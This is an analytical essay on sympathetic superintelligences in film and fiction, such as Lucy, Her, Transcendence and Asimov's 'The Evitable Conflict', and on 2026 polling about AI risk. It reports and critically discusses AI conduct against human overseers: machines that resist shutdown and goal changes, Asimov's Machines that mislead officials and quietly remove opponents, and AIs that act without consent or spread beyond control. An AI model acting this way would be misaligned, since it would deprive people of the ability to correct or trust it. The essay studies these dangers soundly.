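# Sympathetic superintelligence in fiction and its effect on public attitudes to AI risk

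## The question and the state of public opinion

Science fiction has many sympathetic superintelligences, minds far above the human level that the audience likes, trusts or would be glad to live alongside. In the film *Lucy* (2014), a drug multiplies a young woman's mental powers. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, and in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, vast machine minds run a rich and peaceful civilisation. People disagree about whether such stories change public attitudes to the dangers of advanced AI, and in which direction.

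A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. An enhanced intelligence is a human mind raised far above the normal level by a drug, surgery, an implant or copying into a computer. An enhanced mind may become a superintelligence, as happens in the film Lucy, but it begins with human attachments and a human upbringing, whereas a machine has only the goals its makers manage to give it. AI risk means the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. Pollsters often ask about other harms of AI, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, in the same questionnaire, but a person can fear losing her job to AI and still think a catastrophe far-fetched.

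### Liking, trusting and wanting

A portrayal can be sympathetic in three ways. The audience may like the character, such as the warm and funny Samantha in *Her*. The audience may trust the character's intentions. In *Transcendence* (2014), a scientist whose mind now runs on a computer frightens nearly everyone around him, but the ending suggests that he meant well. Or the audience may want the world that the machines bring. In *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space explains that his people gave robots the power to punish all aggression and have lived in peace ever since, though the only robot on screen, Gort, is a silent giant with no charm.

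*The Day the Earth Stood Still* offers an attractive outcome, although its robot, Gort, is not likeable. Ava, the captive robot in *Ex Machina* (2014), is likeable but does not have good intentions. Many viewers side with her until she escapes and leaves the young man who helped her locked inside. A finding that a film made its audience "more positive" about a machine is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether the researchers asked how likeable the machine was, whether viewers trusted it, or how they felt about the future.

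### Why a cleverer mind need not be a kinder one

Much of the worry about superintelligence rests on two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished an agent's intelligence from its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a machine could be brilliant at physics, strategy and persuasion and care only about calculating more digits of pi. On this view, greater intelligence would make the machine better at calculating digits but would not make it care about people.

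The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means. The pi machine needs processors and electricity, so it has a reason to acquire them. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot calculate while off, and a reason to stop its programmers from changing its goal, because it would then produce fewer digits. A machine built to cure a disease would have the same reasons, so a machine could endanger people without disliking them. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, describes these strategies as "good tricks" of means-end reasoning that are not benign.

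Both claims have critics. Philosophers who believe that objective moral truths exist, and that anyone who grasps them will be moved by them, will expect a superintelligence to become good. Humans are also a difficult case, because they seem to revise even their deepest goals as they learn. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, starting with the argument that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in idealised mathematical form and in the physical world.

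That is a claim about what is possible, and it allows for a kind superintelligence. A story about one contradicts neither thesis. The conflict arises when the plot makes the character kind because it has become more intelligent. Stories of hostile machines often make a similar mistake. If the computer has to become conscious and hate humanity before it does any harm, the audience learns to look for malice, which neither thesis requires.

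### Six attitudes that a story might change

"Attitude to AI" covers at least six things, and a researcher would measure each with a different question.

- Liking: does the person feel warmly towards AI, or towards a particular machine?
- Willingness to use: would the person take its advice, work beside it or ride in a car that it drives?
- Expected likelihood of catastrophe: how probable does the person think it is that AI will escape control or destroy humanity?
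- Worry: how much does that prospect trouble the person?
- Support for regulation or a halt: what should governments and companies do?
- Moral concern for the machine: would it be wrong to hurt it, or to switch it off?

People can change their minds about one of these without changing their minds about another. Even their general opinion of AI can differ depending on whether they are judging its effect on society or on themselves. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 US adults, taken on 9–13 October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society while 50% called it good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

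People's level of worry also doesn't determine which policies they support. In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults on 16–18 September 2026, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) explains this by two other beliefs that most of them held, that the country must develop AI to compete and that AI can lead to medical breakthroughs. Conversely, someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely may reasonably want a pause because the stakes are so high. Moral concern could even work against caution, since a viewer who pities a machine may object to switching it off without changing her estimate of how dangerous it is.

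### Three expectations

One expectation is that appealing stories make people complacent about AI risk. No superintelligence exists, so viewers have no real experience to compare with the fictional version. Someone who comes to trust Samantha, the AI in *Her*, may extend some of that trust to real systems and the companies that sell them. If the orthogonality thesis is right, though, her charm is not evidence that a real superintelligence would have good goals. On this account, fans of such stories would rate catastrophe as less likely and support restrictions less, or would hand over decisions to AI too readily.

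Others think fiction has instead made the public too afraid of AI. They argue that the best-known machine minds have been killers for decades, so people picture a red-eyed robot when they should be thinking about medicine, or about duller harms such as bias. Appealing stories would then correct a prejudice. Both this view and the worry about complacency predict that a friendly machine on screen lowers fear. They disagree about whether this lower level of fear is the accurate one, and no experiment on audiences can settle that, because the answer depends on how dangerous advanced AI is.

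A third group doubts that either kind of story changes people's attitudes much. They argue that adults know films are invented, choose films that suit views they already hold, and can also draw on news and their own use of AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to reporters about an October 2026 poll, brought up *The Terminator* with little or no prompting and said that people relate to it. But his main concern, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), was that self-driving trucks would take his job. His is only one case, but it shows how a film can come to mind when someone thinks about AI without being the source of their main worry.

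Studies of audiences mostly use two measures of how large an effect or association is. One is the correlation, a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measurements go together across people. A correlation of +1 means that they rise in perfect step, 0 that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 that one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with the other, so a correlation of 0.2 between watching science fiction and fearing AI would account for 4% of the variation in fear. It would not show that the films caused the fear, since fearful people may choose such films, or a third factor, such as age, may influence both.

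Experimenters usually compare a group that saw a film with a group that did not, and divide the gap between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose that worry, on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, averages 4.0 among people who did not see the film and 3.7 among people who did:

(3.7 − 4.0) / 1.5 = −0.2

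Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who did not see the film would report more worry than the average viewer who did. A shift of that size is still not negligible, because if it reached everybody and lasted, the share of the public holding an opinion would fall from 50% to about 42%.

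### What the public thinks in 2026

The share of Americans who are worried about AI depends a good deal on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll two weeks later, 33% rated the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI as high. The gap is smaller than it looks, because it takes less worry to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen than to rate the risk of it as high.

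A poll with graded answers helps to reconcile the two. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The top two answers add up to 37%, close to the ABC figure, and all three to 63%. About a third of Americans therefore seem to consider the danger serious, and about another quarter seem not to rule it out. The firm also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report, states that 55% to 65% of respondents in each of the six countries saw at least a moderate risk.

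The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered US voters at the end of September about superintelligent AI, which it defined for them as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Few recent polls define superintelligence for respondents, so this is one of the most direct recent measures of attitudes to AI risk.

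It is less clear how firmly people hold such views. In October 2025, a YouGov poll for Yahoo asked 1,770 US adults how likely they found several statements about the future. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered every item, at least 24% of the sample thought it likely both that AI would advance beyond human control and that it would never surpass human intelligence. These beliefs don't strictly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile, and people who hold both may have no settled picture of the future for a story to change.

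Most people also do not see AI escaping human control as the main danger. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Some research has found the public more evenly divided. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that 42% of voters expected AI to be more helpful in future and 39% expected it to be more harmful.

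Support for slowing or restricting AI is broad, and here too the wording of the question matters. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a halt to advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. The polling firm Data for Progress polled voters on the idea, as Common Dreams reported. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked in an earlier survey (2025) about a pause until safety is proven. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported on a Reuters/Ipsos question about slowing down in general. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* covered an older YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank.

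| Poll | Date and sample | What people were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | End of September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | More than two-thirds agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Pace of development, four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
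| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | Four days to 20 September 2026; 1,277 US adults | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing; 13% a bad thing |
| Public First for Politico, in Blaze Media | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | Pausing to reduce risks, or carrying on | 48% pause; 31% carry on |
| Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025; US adults | Immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
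| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, in Vox | September 2023; 1,118 Americans | Regulation to prevent superintelligence | 63% in favour |

A ban gets more support when polled alone than when polled beside a milder remedy. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June 2026), which paired most policy options with the strongest objection to each, voters preferred required safeguards both to no regulation and to a ban. An experimenter testing whether a film changes support for restrictions therefore has to decide which restriction to ask about, and the result for one may not apply to another.

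The wariness is not new, and it changed only modestly in a dramatic year. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the exact share at 63%, based on a survey of 17–23 February. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Between the two surveys, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company, and heads of leading AI firms called for a slowdown; 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news of that call. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, so the similarity of their results may be partly luck. Gallup (2026), however, found that attitudes became less favourable in 2026 after two years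 of improvement, especially among young adults.

These figures are evidence against any strong claim that appealing films have lulled the American public, because they show that the public is worried. Such films could still have made people less worried than they would otherwise be. Opinion polls cannot show how worried the same people would have been if they had never seen *Her* or *The Terminator*.

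## Lucy and other stories of enhanced human minds

In Luc Besson's *Lucy* (2014), an ordinary young woman becomes a superintelligence, kills and injures people along the way, and ends the story as humanity's benefactor. The box-office database The Numbers, on its page *Lucy (2014)*, lists worldwide takings of $457,507,776 against a production budget of $40 million. IMDb's total is about 2.5% higher. Unifrance's *Lucy es ya la película francesa más taquillera en el extranjero* reports more than 50 million tickets sold outside France, including 15.7 million in the United States and English-speaking Canada. The total was then a record for a French film.

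Lucy starts as a student, is an enhanced human for nearly the whole story, and becomes a computer only at the very end. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argued that people use the word "singularity", meaning a leap in intelligence after which human affairs could not continue as before, for two quite different scenarios. In the first, often presented as a catastrophe, machines become more intelligent than people. In the second, usually presented as a triumph, people merge with technology, become superintelligent themselves and escape disease, ageing and hunger. Eden complained that the popular media confuse the two scenarios, and Besson combines them in a single character.

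### What happens in Lucy

Lucy is an American student in Taipei. Her new boyfriend forces her to deliver a briefcase to Mr Jang, a drug lord, whose men shoot the boyfriend and seize her. They sew a bag of a synthetic drug called CPH4 into her abdomen for her to carry to Europe. When one of them kicks her in the stomach, the bag splits and the drug floods her body. In the story, the drug lets her use the nine-tenths of the brain that people normally cannot.

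Lucy stops feeling pain, loses most of her emotions, and gains the power to read minds and move objects by thought. She kills her captors, escapes, and shoots a taxi driver because he does not speak English. At a hospital, where she wants a surgeon to remove what is left of the bag, she shoots a patient dead because his tumour is inoperable, as the film site The Shiznit recounts. During her own operation she phones her mother, says she can remember being born, and thanks her for all the kisses.

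Lucy then reads in Jang's mind where the three other couriers are going. She contacts Samuel Norman, a scientist who studies the brain's capacity, tells him she will die within 24 hours, and asks what she should do with her new knowledge. He suggests she pass it on. On the flight to Paris her cells begin to break down, and she takes more of the drug to hold herself together. A French police captain, Pierre Del Rio, helps her find the other bags. She drives him through Paris fast, against the traffic, and later kisses him as a "reminder".

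At her request, the scientists in Norman's laboratory inject her with all the remaining CPH4. Her body turns into a black substance that spreads over the computers and fuses with them into one machine. Her mind travels back through time to an early human ancestor, also called Lucy, whose fingertip she touches, and then to the Big Bang. Jang breaks in and fires at her head, but she vanishes. The black computer offers Norman a flash drive containing what she has learned and then crumbles away. When Del Rio asks where she is, he receives a text message that reads "I am everywhere."

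### How Besson keeps the audience on her side

Lucy shoots strangers and causes crashes across Paris while on a drug, but Besson keeps viewers from judging her by these acts alone in several ways, first by making her a victim. She begins the film as a frightened young woman among murderers, so by the time she picks up a gun, viewers have a strong reason to want her to use it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Lucy* credits Scarlett Johansson's realistic terror in these early scenes with grounding the invulnerable figure she later becomes.

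The story also follows Lucy closely. Viewers watch the drug spread through her blood, hear her call her mother, and see phone signals as she sees them, in lines of coloured light. They learn much less about the people she harms. The hospital patient has no name or history, and the fairly full plot summary in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction omits his death. Her enemies are also much worse than she is, which makes her look restrained. Besson described Lucy as the ultimate intelligence and Jang, who fills a hotel suite with corpses, as the ultimate devil.

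In *O pen drive de Lucy*, a feminist study of the film, Benício and Cavalcanti (2022) point out that audiences see the star, Johansson, as well as Lucy, and cannot separate the two. *Esquire* named Johansson the sexiest woman alive while the film was in production, and she had recently voiced the AI in *Her*. The RogerEbert.com review of *Lucy* argues that only her control of body, voice and eyes keeps the film from becoming tiresome. Viewers can therefore go on liking Johansson after Lucy has become cold.

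The last of Besson's narrative devices, Lucy's departure, bears most directly on AI risk. She hands over her knowledge and leaves, so nobody in the film has to live under a mind that can read thoughts and control every electronic device. If she had stayed, the other characters would have had to decide whether to obey her and what to do if she was wrong.

These devices appeal to different kinds of sympathy. Lucy is most likeable at the start, when she has no power. Viewers' trust in her intentions depends mainly on the ending, when she has almost unlimited power and they have seen very little of what she wants, so they have to rely on the warmth they felt toward her in the first half-hour.

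Flick Filosopher's *Lucy movie review* objects that Lucy kills an innocent bystander who is not even in her way, and shows utter disregard for the damage she causes in the car chase. RogerEbert.com likens her to a 1950s monster that grows stronger and hungrier with everything people fire at it. The film-maker Josephine Decker, in *Josephine Decker (Butter on the Latch) Talks Luc Besson's Lucy*, finds it odd that Besson seems to criticise violence and disconnection from others while making them the source of the fun.

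Besson may have planned some of this unease. While Jang's men close in on Lucy at the hotel, he cuts to a big cat hunting a deer. The cat most obviously represents the gangsters, but Benício and Cavalcanti noticed that Lucy wears a jacket with a big-cat print, so a viewer who knows the rest of the story can see her as the predator and Jang's gang as the prey.

### Her conduct and the theory of superintelligence

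Lucy behaves much as instrumental convergence predicts. She seeks means useful for nearly any goal, and the plot gives her an excuse each time.

| What Lucy does | The general means she gains | The excuse in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Takes more CPH4 when her cells begin to fail | Survival | She will die without it |
| Has the last three bags injected | Greater intelligence | She has agreed to share what she learns |
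| Reads Jang's mind to find the couriers | Information and resources | The drug belongs to criminals |
| Kills her captors and shoots the patient | Removal of obstacles | The captors are murderers; the patient is dying |
| Absorbs the laboratory's computers | Computing power | The scientists there are helping her |

Lucy departs from the theory in doing little to protect the goals she already has. She loves her parents and can tell that her feelings are fading, but her only response is to kiss Del Rio. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction interprets the kiss as her attempt to remember what people are like.

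Lucy's feelings fade as her intelligence grows, which fits the orthogonality thesis well enough. In a hostile review published in July 2014 on Futurisms, a blog of the journal The New Atlantis, the reviewer interprets the film in nearly the same way, without naming the thesis. He suspects that Lucy always put herself first and that hyperintelligence simply makes her better at it. He finds that she shows little regard for any life that stands in her way and sees no change of heart that would account for the ending's redemptive tone.

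The ending is harder to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis. One explanation is that Lucy became good by becoming intelligent enough, through some insight that comes only with full use of the brain, but the thesis gives us reason not to rely on that inference. The plot also allows a more modest explanation, in which Lucy asked Norman what to do with her knowledge and followed his advice. On this reading, a human supplied her final goal while she was still willing to take advice, and her later growth made her better at achieving it. She may also have kept some of the affection she expressed to her mother on the telephone.

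A viewer can fairly conclude from *Lucy* that a person who became superintelligent might keep some human purposes or accept a good suggestion. The film gives no reason to expect the same of a machine, which would not have human ties like Lucy's to the mother she telephones. The film also doesn't show that Lucy herself was safe, just as her reaching her destination after driving against the traffic in Paris doesn't show that this is a safe way to drive. Besson chose the ending, and he could have given the same woman, with the same powers, a goal that required her to keep the city's electricity for herself.

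*Lucy* nevertheless depicts the danger, which Eden attributes to indifference, more accurately than many films with a hostile machine. Lucy harms the taxi driver and the patient because they are in the way or irrelevant, not because she hates them.

The film's best-known error is the claim, made on its poster, that the average person uses 10% of the brain. Healthy people use virtually all of it, though not every part equally hard at every moment. Besson builds the error into the film by marking Lucy's progress with a percentage that climbs to 100. Scientific American's *What Chappie Says, and Doesn't Say, About Artificial Intelligence* cites the film as one with a "fundamentally stupid premise". The science fiction novelist Hertling (2014) was more forgiving and suggested treating the percentage as a power gauge that runs from human to ultimate posthuman.

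The percentage is still misleading as a gauge in two ways. It makes superintelligence look like the completion of something everybody already has, so Lucy seems to become more fully human rather than foreign. It also has a maximum, and the story ends when Lucy reaches 100%, whereas theorists of superintelligence know of no natural point at which a machine's abilities would stop growing.

### Transcendence and the warning from four scientists

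*Transcendence*, which opened three months before *Lucy*, keeps the AI researcher Will Caster (Johnny Depp) under suspicion for much of the film and clears him at the end. Lucy, by contrast, has the audience's sympathy from the start and then strains it.

Anti-technology terrorists shoot Caster with a radioactive bullet. Before he dies, his wife Evelyn copies his mind into a computer, and he immediately asks her to connect him to the internet. His friend Max doubts that the uploaded mind is really Caster. Over two years the uploaded Caster builds a laboratory town in the desert, where he heals sick and disabled people with microscopic machines. Evelyn becomes afraid when she discovers that he can also control the people he has healed. The government and the terrorists together attack the site with artillery and a computer virus. Caster has only enough power left either to heal the dying Evelyn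 or to accept the virus and save Max, whom the terrorists are threatening to kill. He accepts the virus. As he dies, he tells Evelyn that he was carrying out her own wish to repair the natural world. The virus shuts down computer networks everywhere, and in the last scene a few surviving particles from his machines clean a puddle of oil in the couple's garden.

The people who feared Caster therefore turn out to have wrecked civilisation by mistake. Yet they had good reasons to fear him, because he had spread through the world's computers, gained control over human bodies, and could not prove what he wanted. A superintelligence with bad intentions could also have healed the sick for two years if it needed time and willing helpers. Max and Evelyn learn the truth only because Caster gives up his life and his power in front of them, and people who face a real system cannot count on such evidence.

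Viewers disagreed about which side the film took. The futurist blogger Danaylov (2014) found it refreshing that a mainstream Hollywood film about the singularity was not the work of "sensationalist Luddites". The critic Scott Foundas, quoted in Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, connected the film with the culture of technophobia that produced the murderous computer of *2001*. Science Friday's *Science Goes To The Movies* (2014), the programme note for a radio discussion, summarises the plot as an upload "with disastrous consequences", omitting the vindication that is the point of the last half-hour.

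Four scientists also used the film's release to write about AI risk. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014) in the Huffington Post in April, as the film opened in the United States. They wrote that the film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so could be "our worst mistake ever". Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published a slightly different version in The Independent on 1 May.

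Hawking and colleagues' argument does not depend on the film's plot. They say that no physical law prevents anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than a human brain. Machines with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good pointed out in 1965, though the process might not look as it does in the film. The short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on whether anybody can. Hawking and colleagues compare the situation to receiving a message from a superior alien civilisation that it will arrive in a few decades, and suggest that humanity is more or less replying that it will leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem, and the University of Cambridge (2014) announced the article as a call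 for more research.

They feared that audiences would become complacent by dismissing the whole subject as entertainment, which a film about a monstrous computer could encourage just as easily. They did not claim that Caster's good intentions would make audiences trust machines, which is the usual fear about sympathetic portrayals. To test their worry, a researcher would need to ask viewers whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect, rather than how much they liked Caster.

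The article also shows that a film can help publicise a warning whatever the film's own message is. Oxford University Press' *The viability of Transcendence* used the film in the same way, to introduce videos in which Bostrom discussed machine intelligence, shortly before his book *Superintelligence* came out. The writer at Electronic Design passed the four scientists' warning on to engineers while admitting that he had not seen the film. *Transcendence* took only about $103 million worldwide, less than a quarter of what *Lucy* earned, so some people may well have come across the warning without seeing the film.

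### Charlie, Leon and Eddie

In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, a 1959 short story that he expanded into a novel in 1966, surgeons raise the intelligence of Charlie Gordon, a man with a learning disability, until he surpasses the scientists studying him. Charlie tells the story in progress reports, and their spelling and grammar improve as he does. He learns that the workmates he thought were his friends were laughing at him, and he becomes lonely, impatient and at times arrogant. He then discovers that the effect will not last, reports the flaw for the benefit of science, and returns to his original level of intelligence.

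Keyes makes Charlie more sympathetic than Lucy without suggesting that intelligence improved his character. Charlie was kind before the operation and has to struggle to be kind after it. He threatens nobody and is himself the one at risk, so a reader who comes away wary of enhancement will probably be worried about what it could do to a patient. Charlie is a genius at his peak, but he does not far surpass the best human minds as a superintelligence would, and the story has little bearing on AI risk.

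In Ted Chiang's 1991 story "Understand", the narrator, Leon, receives a hormone treatment for brain damage after nearly drowning, and it makes him far more intelligent than any normal person. Like Lucy, he obtains a further dose, evades the authorities and exploits computer systems with ease. He wants to perceive ever larger and more beautiful patterns, and ordinary people hardly interest him. He discovers a second patient, Reynolds, who has become just as intelligent on the same hormone and wants to use his abilities to save the world. The two understand each other almost perfectly but cannot agree. They fight, and Reynolds kills Leon.

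Few stories illustrate the orthogonality thesis as neatly as Chiang's. Leon and Reynolds have the same enhancement and comparable intelligence, but they care about different things, and nothing either of them learns persuades the other. The ending is also less comforting than that of Besson's *Lucy*, because the benevolent Reynolds kills Leon, the narrator whose thoughts readers have been following. A reader may find Leon fascinating and prefer the future Reynolds wants, but have little wish to meet either of them.

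In the film *Limitless* (2011), a pill turns Eddie Morra, a failing writer, into a brilliant investor. His dealer explains it with a variant of the myth in Besson's film, claiming that people can use only 20% of their brains. Eddie still wants much the same things, which are money, success and his girlfriend back, but the pill makes him good at getting them. He suffers blackouts and may have killed a woman during one of them. The film never settles whether he did, and it ends with him rich and running for the Senate. Alan Glynn's novel *The Dark Fields* (2001), on which the film is based, ends badly for him.

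Of all these stories, *Limitless* appeals most strongly to viewers' own ambitions, because they naturally wonder whether they would take the pill. Wanting to enhance oneself may be unrelated to wanting a company to build a superintelligent machine, and a survey question about approval of mind uploading or smart drugs would not show whether the two are related.

### What a reading of the film cannot show

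Critics interpret *Lucy* in incompatible ways. The Week's *Lucy is the shot in the arm the superhero genre needs* praises the film for the same loss of fellow feeling that repelled Flick Filosopher. The columnist compares Lucy with Doctor Manhattan, the once-human character in *Watchmen* who grows too powerful to relate to people, and welcomes a superhuman who does not share ordinary human impulses. Film Obsessive's *Lucy an underrated summer blockbuster overflowing with brains complexity* describes her as turning into a "techno-utopian fantasy". Riverin (2018) reads the film through feminist and posthumanist theory and focuses on what becoming digital does to a woman's body. Besson put material for all these readings into the film, so none of these critics has necessarily misread it.

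Viewers who were not critics disagreed just as much. A contributor to the left-wing site Daily Kos saw Lucy as a heroine of human unity who would infuriate admirers of Ayn Rand. One reader commented under the review in The New Atlantis that the lesson was to develop all our God-given capacity, including heart and spirit. Another thought the film was stupid but found an insight in it, that even a being that was once human might not care how many people it harmed in pursuing what it wanted. He connected this with the worry about superintelligent AI.

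His comment runs against the expectation that a sympathetic portrayal makes people complacent, but he already knew the arguments about superintelligence, so the warning he saw in the film may have come from them. People who post about a film online are a small and talkative part of its audience, and box-office figures don't measure beliefs. A close reading can identify what a story encourages viewers to feel and suggest questions to ask them. But only a survey, preferably done before and after they saw the film, could have shown what the other 50 million ticket buyers concluded about AI, if anything.

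## Benevolent machine minds in film and novels

Unlike Lucy, who had a mother before she had any powers, a machine superintelligence has no human past to explain its kindness. Writers have mostly used one of three other reasons: the machine is intelligent enough to see what is right, its makers gave it good goals, or it came to care about the people it knew. Many stories mix these reasons, and few spend much time on what anyone could have done if the machine had turned out badly.

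### Likeable robots

Many of the best-loved machines in films are far from superintelligent. The hero of *WALL-E* (2008) is a rubbish compactor who collects trinkets and falls in love. In *Robot & Frank* (2012), a care robot looks after a retired jewel thief with a failing memory, and helps him burgle houses because the planning keeps his mind active. Neither robot is powerful enough to take over human society, and Frank can erase his robot's memory, which he does near the end of the film.

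Researchers have mostly studied reactions to robots of roughly human ability or less, and their results may not apply to a mind that nobody can switch off. *WALL-E* has a likeable robot, but it also shows an unattractive world run by machines. The humans live on a spaceship where machines meet their every need, and they have become so idle that they can hardly walk. The ship's autopilot refuses to take them home, and the captain has to turn it off by hand.

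### Her and the operating systems that leave

Samantha, the AI in Spike Jonze's *Her*, begins as a consumer product. When Theodore installs the software, it asks whether he is social, which voice he would prefer and how he gets on with his mother. It interrupts his last answer and creates a personality to suit him. Samantha chooses her name from a book of baby names that she reads in two hundredths of a second. She sorts his email and makes him laugh. Without asking him, she sends a selection of the letters he has written to a publisher, who accepts them.

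Samantha soon outgrows Theodore, who learns that she is talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. She and other operating systems create a more intelligent version of the dead philosopher Alan Watts and write an upgrade that lets them think without relying on matter. Then all the operating systems leave. Samantha says a tender goodbye and compares staying with Theodore to reading a book whose words have drifted very far apart.

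Jonze never explains why Samantha is good. Her makers presumably designed her to be pleasant, and she learned much about love from Theodore, but neither fully explains why she stays gentle after changing herself so much. Her talk of growth and love suggests that she has become wiser as well as cleverer. The orthogonality thesis gives us no reason to rely on wisdom growing with intelligence. A system whose only goal was to keep its customers subscribed could have been just as warm in the early scenes, when warmth would have served that goal.

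Nobody in the film tries to stop her, and nobody could have. The company that sold her plays no part after the sale. When she goes silent for a few minutes to install the upgrade, Theodore runs through the streets in a panic because he is afraid of losing her, and he hardly asks what she has installed. Jonze presents the operating systems' move off hardware that people own as part of growing up, but that step would be useful for almost any goal, including a bad one.

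He then has them leave, as Besson did with Lucy. This removes the main source of conflict in Bostrom's account, because minds that need no matter do not compete with people for electricity or other resources. A real superintelligence would run on computers and have much less reason to leave.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov's machines are benevolent by design. *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950) ends with "The Evitable Conflict", a story about four vast computers, the Machines, that plan the world economy. Like all Asimov's robots, they obey the Three Laws of Robotics. A robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless an order would break that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so would break either of the other two. By 2052, the year Deseret News (2026) gives for the story, the Machines have ended famine, waste and unemployment.

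Then small things go wrong, and Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, tours the four regions to find out why. In the East, one food plant has shut down several vats and laid off a few thousand workers. Vrasayana has lost his iodine works because the Machine did not warn him that a more efficient plant was opening in the same city. A canal in Mexico is two months late after a cave-in, and its engineer, Villafranca, insists that the Machine changed its answer after the accident.

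The regional officials are not worried. One thinks errors naturally increase as an economy becomes more complicated. Another assumes Villafranca is making excuses. When technicians ask a Machine directly, it tells them that the matter "admits of no explanation".

Susan Calvin, an elderly robot psychologist, finds that the errors affect people connected with the Society for Humanity, a group that wants to take power back from the Machines. The Machines have concluded that the world would suffer great harm without them and have been quietly removing their opponents from influential positions, according to LitCharts' study guide *The Evitable Conflict*. They have in effect rewritten the First Law to protect humanity as a whole. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"* describes this as sacrificing individuals for the good of humanity, although the individuals lose only money and position.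 Calvin thinks the result is wonderful, but Byerley thinks it is horrible.

In "The Evitable Conflict", Asimov worked out a case of instrumental convergence some sixty years before Bostrom named it. The Machines protect themselves and mislead officials because they cannot look after humanity if somebody destroys them, not because they want to rule. The story is uncomfortable because most people would approve of their goal.

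It is also hard to see who could stop Asimov's Machines. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains that earlier computers helped design them, so humans alone cannot check how they work. One regional official boasts that his people could manage without their Machine if they had to, but they have never tried. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes Irving Good's 1965 conclusion that the first self-improving machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, whereas Asimov's Machines will not explain even why a canal is late.

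Calvin's defence is that people never controlled their future, because they were always at the mercy of economic and social forces they did not understand. That may be true, but the Machines, unlike those forces, act on a judgement about what is good for humanity. A citizen who thinks they have misjudged it cannot correct them, and if she organises a protest, her business may fail. Readers still interpret the ending differently. Asimov Reviews, a fan site, reads Calvin's answer as the promise of a better future than people could manage alone, while Deseret News says Asimov left the reader to choose between Calvin and Byerley.

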